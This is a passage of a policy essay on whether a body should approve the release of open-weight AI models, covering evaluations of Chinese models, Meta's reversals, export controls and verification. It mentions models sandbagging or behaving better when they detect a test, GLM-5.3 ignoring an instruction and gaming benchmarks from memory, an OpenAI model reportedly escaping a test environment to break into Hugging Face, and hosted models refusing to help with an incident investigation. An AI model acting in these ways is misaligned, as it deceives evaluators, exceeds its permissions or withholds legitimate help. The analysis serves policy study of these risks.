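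Models can also be more dangerous when used together. In simulated break-ins described in dualuse's blog post *deepseek v4 thinks different*, DeepSeek V4 Pro did not materially improve on existing open-weight models by itself, but it did when combined with GLM 5.1, another Chinese open-weight model. A reviewer who tested V4 Pro alone would have found little marginal risk. Evaluators can't test every combination, but they could at least test a new model together with the strongest one already available to download.

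OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss is also becoming outdated. In 2025 the altered copy was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best systems were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The tests differ, and AISI's figure is for the most advanced systems, most of which are closed. Still, showing that a model is no more capable than o3 would hardly reassure a regulator today.

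### Who tested the Chinese models, and when

Governments and security firms have tested the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026, usually after anyone could download them.

| Model | Weights public | Outside evaluation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April | CAISI, published 1 May | After release |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI, completed 8 July | 22 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI, published 23 July | 4 days before |
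| GLM-5.3 | Late August | CAISI, published 17 September | About 3 weeks after |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August | Japan's AI Safety Institute, published 30 October | About 2 months after |

Kimi K3 is the exception because Moonshot offered it through its own servers on 16 July and held back the weights for 11 days. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on the browser test alone, where it scored 32 per cent against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If the two institutes had found something alarming, they would have had very little time, four days, to confirm it on fine-tuned copies.

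AISI planned to run its standard tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. An approving body can't wait until then. It would have to make Northmere hand over the weights or let the evaluators fine-tune the model on the company's own machines, and it would be natural to include this requirement in the January permission.

Z.ai's two-week delay gave its security partners more time with GLM-5.3, but the government results still came too late to affect the release. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks, a finding that was useful to people defending networks.

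An outside evaluator can reach a very different conclusion from the developer. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some of them were not public. V4 Pro scored 5 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 16 points below it on a private software test that CAISI had built. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

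DeepSeek's tests made V4 Pro look more capable, which helps attract users. A developer asking for permission to publish would want its tests to find as little dangerous ability as possible. In both cases the developer has a reason to be selective about tests, so the body should choose them itself.

It would also have to look at more than a single overall score. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

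p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task. But the overall score weights five subjects equally, and hacking is only one of them. V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of the problems on one mathematics test. It solved an estimated 32 per cent of CAISI's hacking puzzles, the same share as the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini. A model that was better at hacking and worse at mathematics could get a similar overall score and be far more dangerous to publish.

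Developers' own documents are often little help. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, the developer's description of the model, and about three quarters of the cards covered safety in some form. But many gave only general warnings, such as that the model might produce harmful content, and left out how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards failed. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones.

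### What a clean result can hide

Attackers can make more attempts than evaluators do. AISI estimated that one attempt at its long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make 71 with V4 Pro. If a model completes an attack in 3 per cent of independent attempts, evaluators who try ten times will see no success about 74 per cent of the time, while an attacker who tries 71 times will succeed at least once almost 90 per cent of the time.

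Repeated attempts help some attackers more than others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. They point out that a well-funded group might make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, where nobody is watching, but that hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably expose an intruder.

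Evaluators could allow for later improvements from better tools or fine-tuning by setting the approval limit below the level they consider dangerous. Nobody has established how large that margin should be, and a wide one would also block the release of some harmless models.

Some tests make a model look more capable than it is. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find weaknesses that researchers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, code memorised during training contributed to the answer, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The model could compare the altered code with the original it remembered. An attacker looking for an unknown weakness has no clean original to compare with, so the score may exaggerate the danger. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code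 from memory after Irregular told it not to.

GLM-5.3 also did well in Irregular's tests of complete attacks. It refused none of 13 scenarios based on real incidents and completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. These scenarios required it to move through simulated networks and recover from failed approaches, so they are better evidence of how much it could help an intruder than a search for planted mistakes is.

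A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3 in August 2026 and found that the model almost always showed specific awareness of being evaluated, even when it did nothing wrong. Recognising a test is therefore not by itself a sign of deceit, but it makes good behaviour during the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

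For open-weight release, a model that hides an ability during evaluation is a bigger problem than one that only pretends to behave well, because anyone with the weights can change how the model behaves. Training a copy to perform as well as it can, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, should make it harder for the model to hide what it can do. This is another reason to test altered copies, though they might still hide some abilities.

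Anzen Research also found that some of its results on refusals and knowledge reflected the company hosting Kimi K3 rather than the model. The scores for misbehaviour and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations. If evaluators test Northmere's model only through Northmere's own servers, they may credit the model with filters that people who download it won't get.

Tests of the model leave out society's other defences as well as vaccines. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody gave it a way in. Testing the model can't show how many hospitals have systems like that. In biology, the danger depends partly on whether companies that make DNA to order check their orders, and Petropoulos and colleagues recommend more rigorous screening. The body would therefore need a second report in October,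 from software maintainers and health agencies, on how quickly they could respond to what the model can do.

### Mistakes the developer can still correct

If evaluators miss a way round a closed model's safeguards, the developer can block it for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If they miss a dangerous ability, the developer can limit the model to vetted customers or withdraw it. If they underestimate how many criminals will use the model, the developer can ban the accounts it detects and study their requests to see what they were trying to do. AISI notes that once the weights are public, these options are "lost permanently".

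A false alarm is easier to correct than a missed danger. If Northmere's model had memorised the test answers and evaluators wrongly judged it dangerous as a result, they could test it again with new code, and the company could publish the weights a few months late.

The body could therefore let Northmere sell access through its servers after a fairly short review and give the evaluators more time before deciding whether to allow release of the weights. The short review would focus on whether the safeguards work and whether Northmere can detect misuse, since Northmere could fix most failures in either after sales began. The longer review would focus on what altered copies can do, because Northmere could not correct a mistake about that once the weights were published.

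## Whether developers, regulators and other countries keep to the decision

A refusal in October is useful only if it lasts. By then Northmere has paid for the training and its customers are waiting. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper on economic policy by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, explains why governments often give way at this point. The best rule to announce may not be the best one to enforce once people have acted. People who expect this ignore the rule, so it fails even if the government intended to enforce it.

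One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. A government could discourage building by announcing that it will never pay for flood defences. But builders know that once families live there, building a dam will be better than letting the area flood, so they build. Another example is patents. Promising inventors a temporary monopoly encourages them to invent, but once an invention exists, everybody else would gain if the government let anyone copy it.

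The approving body wants developers to filter their training data, so it announces that any model that fails the evaluation will stay closed. If Northmere skips the filtering and then presents a useful model with a worrying but not disastrous result, the body may prefer to make an exception, much as a government that refused to build a dam to protect a flood plain may build it once people live there. Holding Northmere to a promise made in January to keep its model closed is more like honouring a patent after the invention exists. Publishing a finished model that looks harmless costs almost nothing and benefits thousands of people, so both sides would like to drop the promise. That might be right for this model, but the next developer would expect the same treatment and would not build its security around a closed model.

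The damage starts before anybody breaks the rule. Suppose publication is worth $100 million to Northmere. Careful filtering costs $12 million and raises its chance of a clean evaluation from 60 to 90 per cent. If r is the probability that the body gives way after a bad evaluation, filtering gains Northmere:

0.3 × (1 − r) × $100 million

If the body never gives way, Northmere gains $30 million by filtering, so it filters. If Northmere expects the body to give way more than 60 per cent of the time, the gain is less than the cost of filtering, so it doesn't filter. The body then faces a bad result for four models in ten instead of one in ten, and has to refuse far more often to keep its commitment.

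Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that breaches are obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. The body could publish its grounds for refusal before training starts and let member countries overrule its evaluators only by a large majority. But the body would then be slow to correct a bad threshold, and Z.ai took only about two months to go from GLM-5.2 to the much stronger GLM-5.3.

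### Meta's changes of course

Meta's example suggests that a developer's intention to release weights may not last. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a commercial reason for publishing the Llama models. Unlike closed developers, Meta did not depend on selling access to AI, so releasing the weights did not undercut its revenue, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2025 Zuckerberg was warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, a large Llama model it had announced, according to RedMonk.

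Meta also wrote rules for itself. It described its 2025 Frontier AI Framework as a first version that it expected to update, and has since replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the new version, staff outline early how they plan to deploy each frontier model, including whether the release will be open or closed. They use the plan to choose comparable models and tests. They typically assess the model before adding safeguards, then judge what risk remains afterwards. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve deployment, ask for more tests or demand further safeguards.

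This resembles two-stage approval, except that Meta declares the plan, runs the review and grants the permission. The framework does not bind Meta to its original release plan. It lists a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that would require an updated safety report.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. It ran in Meta's assistant, and selected partners got a private preview through Meta's servers. Fortune (2026) considered this more restrictive than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

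There was a safety argument for keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time, and judged that these reduced the risk enough to release the model in its assistant. The deployed system refused 98 per cent of requests in one set of biology tests. But the detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model.

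It is less clear how much risk publishing Muse Spark would add beyond that of existing open models. Meta compared it with three unnamed open models on the most difficult steps in making chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored higher than the best open model on the chemical steps (66.7 against 53.3) but lower than the best on the biological steps (50.0 against 56.3). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the decision to keep it closed was about safety rather than business.

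Four months later, on 10 August, Meta changed course again and announced Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that can run on a computer with a single graphics card. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Meta had released it that day, while RedMonk wrote that the weights were still "coming soon". Meta also promised to release the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reported that in September Zuckerberg said it was "quite dangerous" for other companies to train advanced models without releasing them, though he did not promise to open all of Meta's own.

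Meta kept the promise on 15 October, 66 days after making it, by publishing the weights under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received extra safety post-training and met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. Meta published detailed results with the weights but said the full evaluation report would follow, so people could download the model before anyone outside Meta could read the full case for releasing it. The announcement does not explain what replaced the monitoring that the April model had needed, and extra post-training is the kind of safeguard that downloaders can most easily remove.

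*Open Weight Durability*, a blog post from September 2026, explains such reversals by arguing that developers open their models when they are behind and close them when they think they are ahead, because training is too expensive to give away a lead. The post predicts that Chinese companies would do the same if they overtook Anthropic and OpenAI. Its author accepts that Meta may always have meant to open the Muse models, but doubts it. Meta's behaviour fits the theory reasonably well. The reason Zuckerberg gave in 2024 also weakened once Meta began offering other companies access through its servers.

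If an approving body had asked Meta about the Muse models before training, the company's answer would have been a poor guide to what happened in October. A developer that says its model will be closed may well want to release the weights a few months later, so the body should keep records of every applicant's training data, even when the applicant has no plans to release the weights.

### An evaluator that cannot refuse

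On 2 June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that avoids the commitment problem because the government would never have to refuse a release. Khan (2026) examined it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend safeguards. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

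Khan thinks disclosure and the threat of later lawsuits would be enough for most models. They would not be enough for models that could cause a catastrophe, since a lawsuit cannot undo one. Khan also objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. But Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and the public.

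The deadline could matter a lot. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted a model every two months, CAISI would have 30 models a year to evaluate. A team that needed four weeks per model could evaluate 13 a year, so two teams would finish 26 and leave four untested. A developer that feared the result could also submit its model when the queue was longest. If the model had open weights, a result that came after release would mostly serve to warn others.

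Eight days after OpenAI did, Anthropic published a plan that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, according to Khan. Only a closed model's deployment can be reversed, so the decision made before release would matter much more for Northmere than for Anthropic.

Governments can stop a finished model, as the United States did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. OpenAI waited until 9 July to release GPT-5.6 broadly, although a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". This is some evidence that officials will hold up a valuable product, but these delays lasted weeks, while the companies ran more tests or repaired safeguards. Officials could have to keep refusing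 the release of Northmere's weights for years, over a problem that the company cannot repair.

### Kimi K3 and the American response

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and made it available through its servers. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for one kind of coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). In less than a week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House science adviser had raised the possibility of sanctions and of a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to RedMonk. Lawfare reported that Bessent described sanctions as "on the table".

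American officials complained mainly about distillation, not about anything an evaluation had found. RedMonk called the accusations unsubstantiated. Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quoted the warning on 23 July and called it a trade argument. Moonshot published the weights four days later anyway.

A ban on use would also have been hard to apply. The Atlantic Council asks what it would mean for an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, an American startup that has improved one, or a European host that offers the improved version. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models' share of business usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in summer 2026. A ban would have forced many American firms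 to replace working software.

Some of them use it for defence. In July an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to preliminary accounts that the Atlantic Council cites. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM, on its own machines. A ban would have removed that option without removing the copies criminals already had.

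If an approving body had existed in July, the United States could have asked it to refuse Kimi K3 on safety grounds while mainly wanting to protect American companies. Such a body would need test results good enough to distinguish safety concerns from protectionism.

### What Beijing wants from open weights

The day after Moonshot's announcement, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the many people who took this as a commitment to open weights read too much into one line. Xi set out four views on AI, of which the first was about openness and innovation, but the second called for risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. The open-source wording dates from a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing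 wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

China gains a lot from publishing model weights. Open models spread Chinese technology around the world, put pressure on American companies' prices, and help Chinese startups attract money and staff. The startups also have too few chips to serve all their users while training new models, so they benefit from letting other people run the models.

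Webster says China's government could stop the country's companies from publishing weights, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to block releases, because the state already watches Chinese internet users closely and the best models need expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely reason for it to step in.

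The Chinese government could build on existing rules. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion in China. By April 2025, 346 services had registered, according to Hogue-Spears. These rules cover services offered to the Chinese public rather than models themselves, so Beijing would have to extend them to cover a company that only publishes weights. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to begin with controlled testing and monitored access through servers, and calls open release the hardest decision because it has been China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad.

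Some Chinese officials may already want limits. Hogue-Spears reports that in summer 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Open releases have continued, with GLM-5.3 in late August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Restricting foreigners' access is different from refusing a dangerous release. China could keep a model from other countries while letting its own companies and army use it. That would prevent a public download but would not address Amodei's greatest worry, that an authoritarian state will have the most powerful AI.

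American opponents of regulation often argue that the United States can't restrict its own companies because China won't restrict Chinese ones. An essay on Lawfare calls this a fallacy. The registration rules support the essay's claim, since China has regulated public AI services for three years. The continued open releases support the opponents' argument, at least for now. If the United States alone refused to let Northmere publish, a Chinese company could take its customers within months.

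### Which export controls still work

Export controls are governments' main tool for keeping technology from other countries. They can cover weights that are still secret and foreigners' use of a model on its developer's servers, as the June order to Anthropic did. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

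Controlling downloads is a poor option. According to Just Security, an online law journal, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an American export rule that exempted published weights, so a developer could avoid control by publishing them.

Hardware is a better target for controls, because people still need chips and memory to run a published model, and many more chips to train its successor. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports strict controls, wants them to cover chips, the networks connecting those chips, advanced memory and technical know-how. It argues that these controls delay China and give the United States time to use its own AI. Just Security agrees that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays, but does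 not think they can determine which country leads in AI once models and methods spread through open releases.

DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still built competitive open-weight models by making better use of what it had. Tighter controls may even encourage open release, if Webster is right that Chinese companies open their models partly because they lack the chips to serve customers.

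Hardware controls are also becoming less effective against people who only want to run a model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta says two Apple desktop computers can run it. Together they have up to 1,024 gigabytes of memory, which is below the 1,280-gigabyte threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring. Governments can hardly stop people from buying desktop computers. Chip controls could therefore slow a foreign group that wanted to build on Northmere's model after publication, but they would not stop a criminal with a few powerful computers from running it.

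### What an international body would have to check

If Northmere commits to withholding its weights, the body has to know for years whether they are still secret. Everybody would see if Northmere published them, but a private sale or a theft is much harder to detect, and Northmere could pass off a deliberate leak as a theft.

Inspectors could check who has access to the servers and how much data leaves the building. Northmere could also give the body a hash of the weights, a short code that matches only an identical file. If the same file later turned up online, the body would know where it came from. But fine-tuning changes the hash, so the body would have to compare the weights themselves to recognise an altered copy. That would probably mean keeping its own copy of the weights, which would be another target for theft.

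Small risks add up over that time. If a withheld model has a 5 per cent chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks within five years is about 23 per cent. With ten such models, the chance that at least one leaks is about 92 per cent. A shorter commitment would reduce this risk.

The body also needs a penalty, because it cannot recall a leaked model. It might refuse to approve Northmere's next training run or cut off the company's supply of chips. The commitment problem applies here too, because once the weights are out, punishing Northmere protects nobody from them, and Northmere's government will ask the body to spare an important company. The penalty deters other developers only if the body imposes it anyway.

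Deferral requires countries to agree on test results within weeks. It does not require the body to promise in advance that the weights will stay secret for years, although a model whose release it refuses needs the same protection. The British and American institutes agreed that quickly on Kimi K3, publishing a joint assessment seven days after Moonshot announced the model. But they are allies, they were testing another country's product, and they did not have to decide whether Moonshot could publish the weights. American and Chinese evaluators would each have to let the other side examine valuable models, and might want to keep their most sensitive tests secret.

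They would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as dangerous. Khan notes that there are still no agreed methods for evaluating cyber and biological abilities. Definitions alone can take years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, the United States had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Thresholds would be easier to agree on before anyone knew whose model would exceed them.

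Even with agreed tests, two countries' evaluators may disagree about a model. In the earlier example, one evaluation caught 80 per cent of dangerous models, wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones, and was worth 4.15 per model. Suppose two countries each run an independent evaluation of that quality at the same cost. If either country can refuse a release, they catch 96 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 19 per cent of harmless ones, and the value rises to about 5.3. If both must agree to refuse, they catch 64 per cent of dangerous models and the value falls to about 2.0. The difference would be smaller in practice, because evaluators who use similar methods will often miss the same things.

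Letting either country block a release works only if both do so for honest reasons. Washington's complaints about Kimi K3 and the reported talks in Beijing suggest that each country would sometimes have other reasons. If one country blocked 18 per cent of the models that both evaluators had cleared, the second evaluation would add nothing. The body could reduce this risk by requiring a country that blocks a model to show the failed test to evaluators from a third country.

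Current diplomacy has not reached this level of detail. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said after meeting Xi in November 2026 that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no specifics. Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" the same month, and the Prime Minister's Office listed human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use among its subjects. Open weights are not on that list, and whether the independent checks would apply to them before publication has yet to be negotiated.
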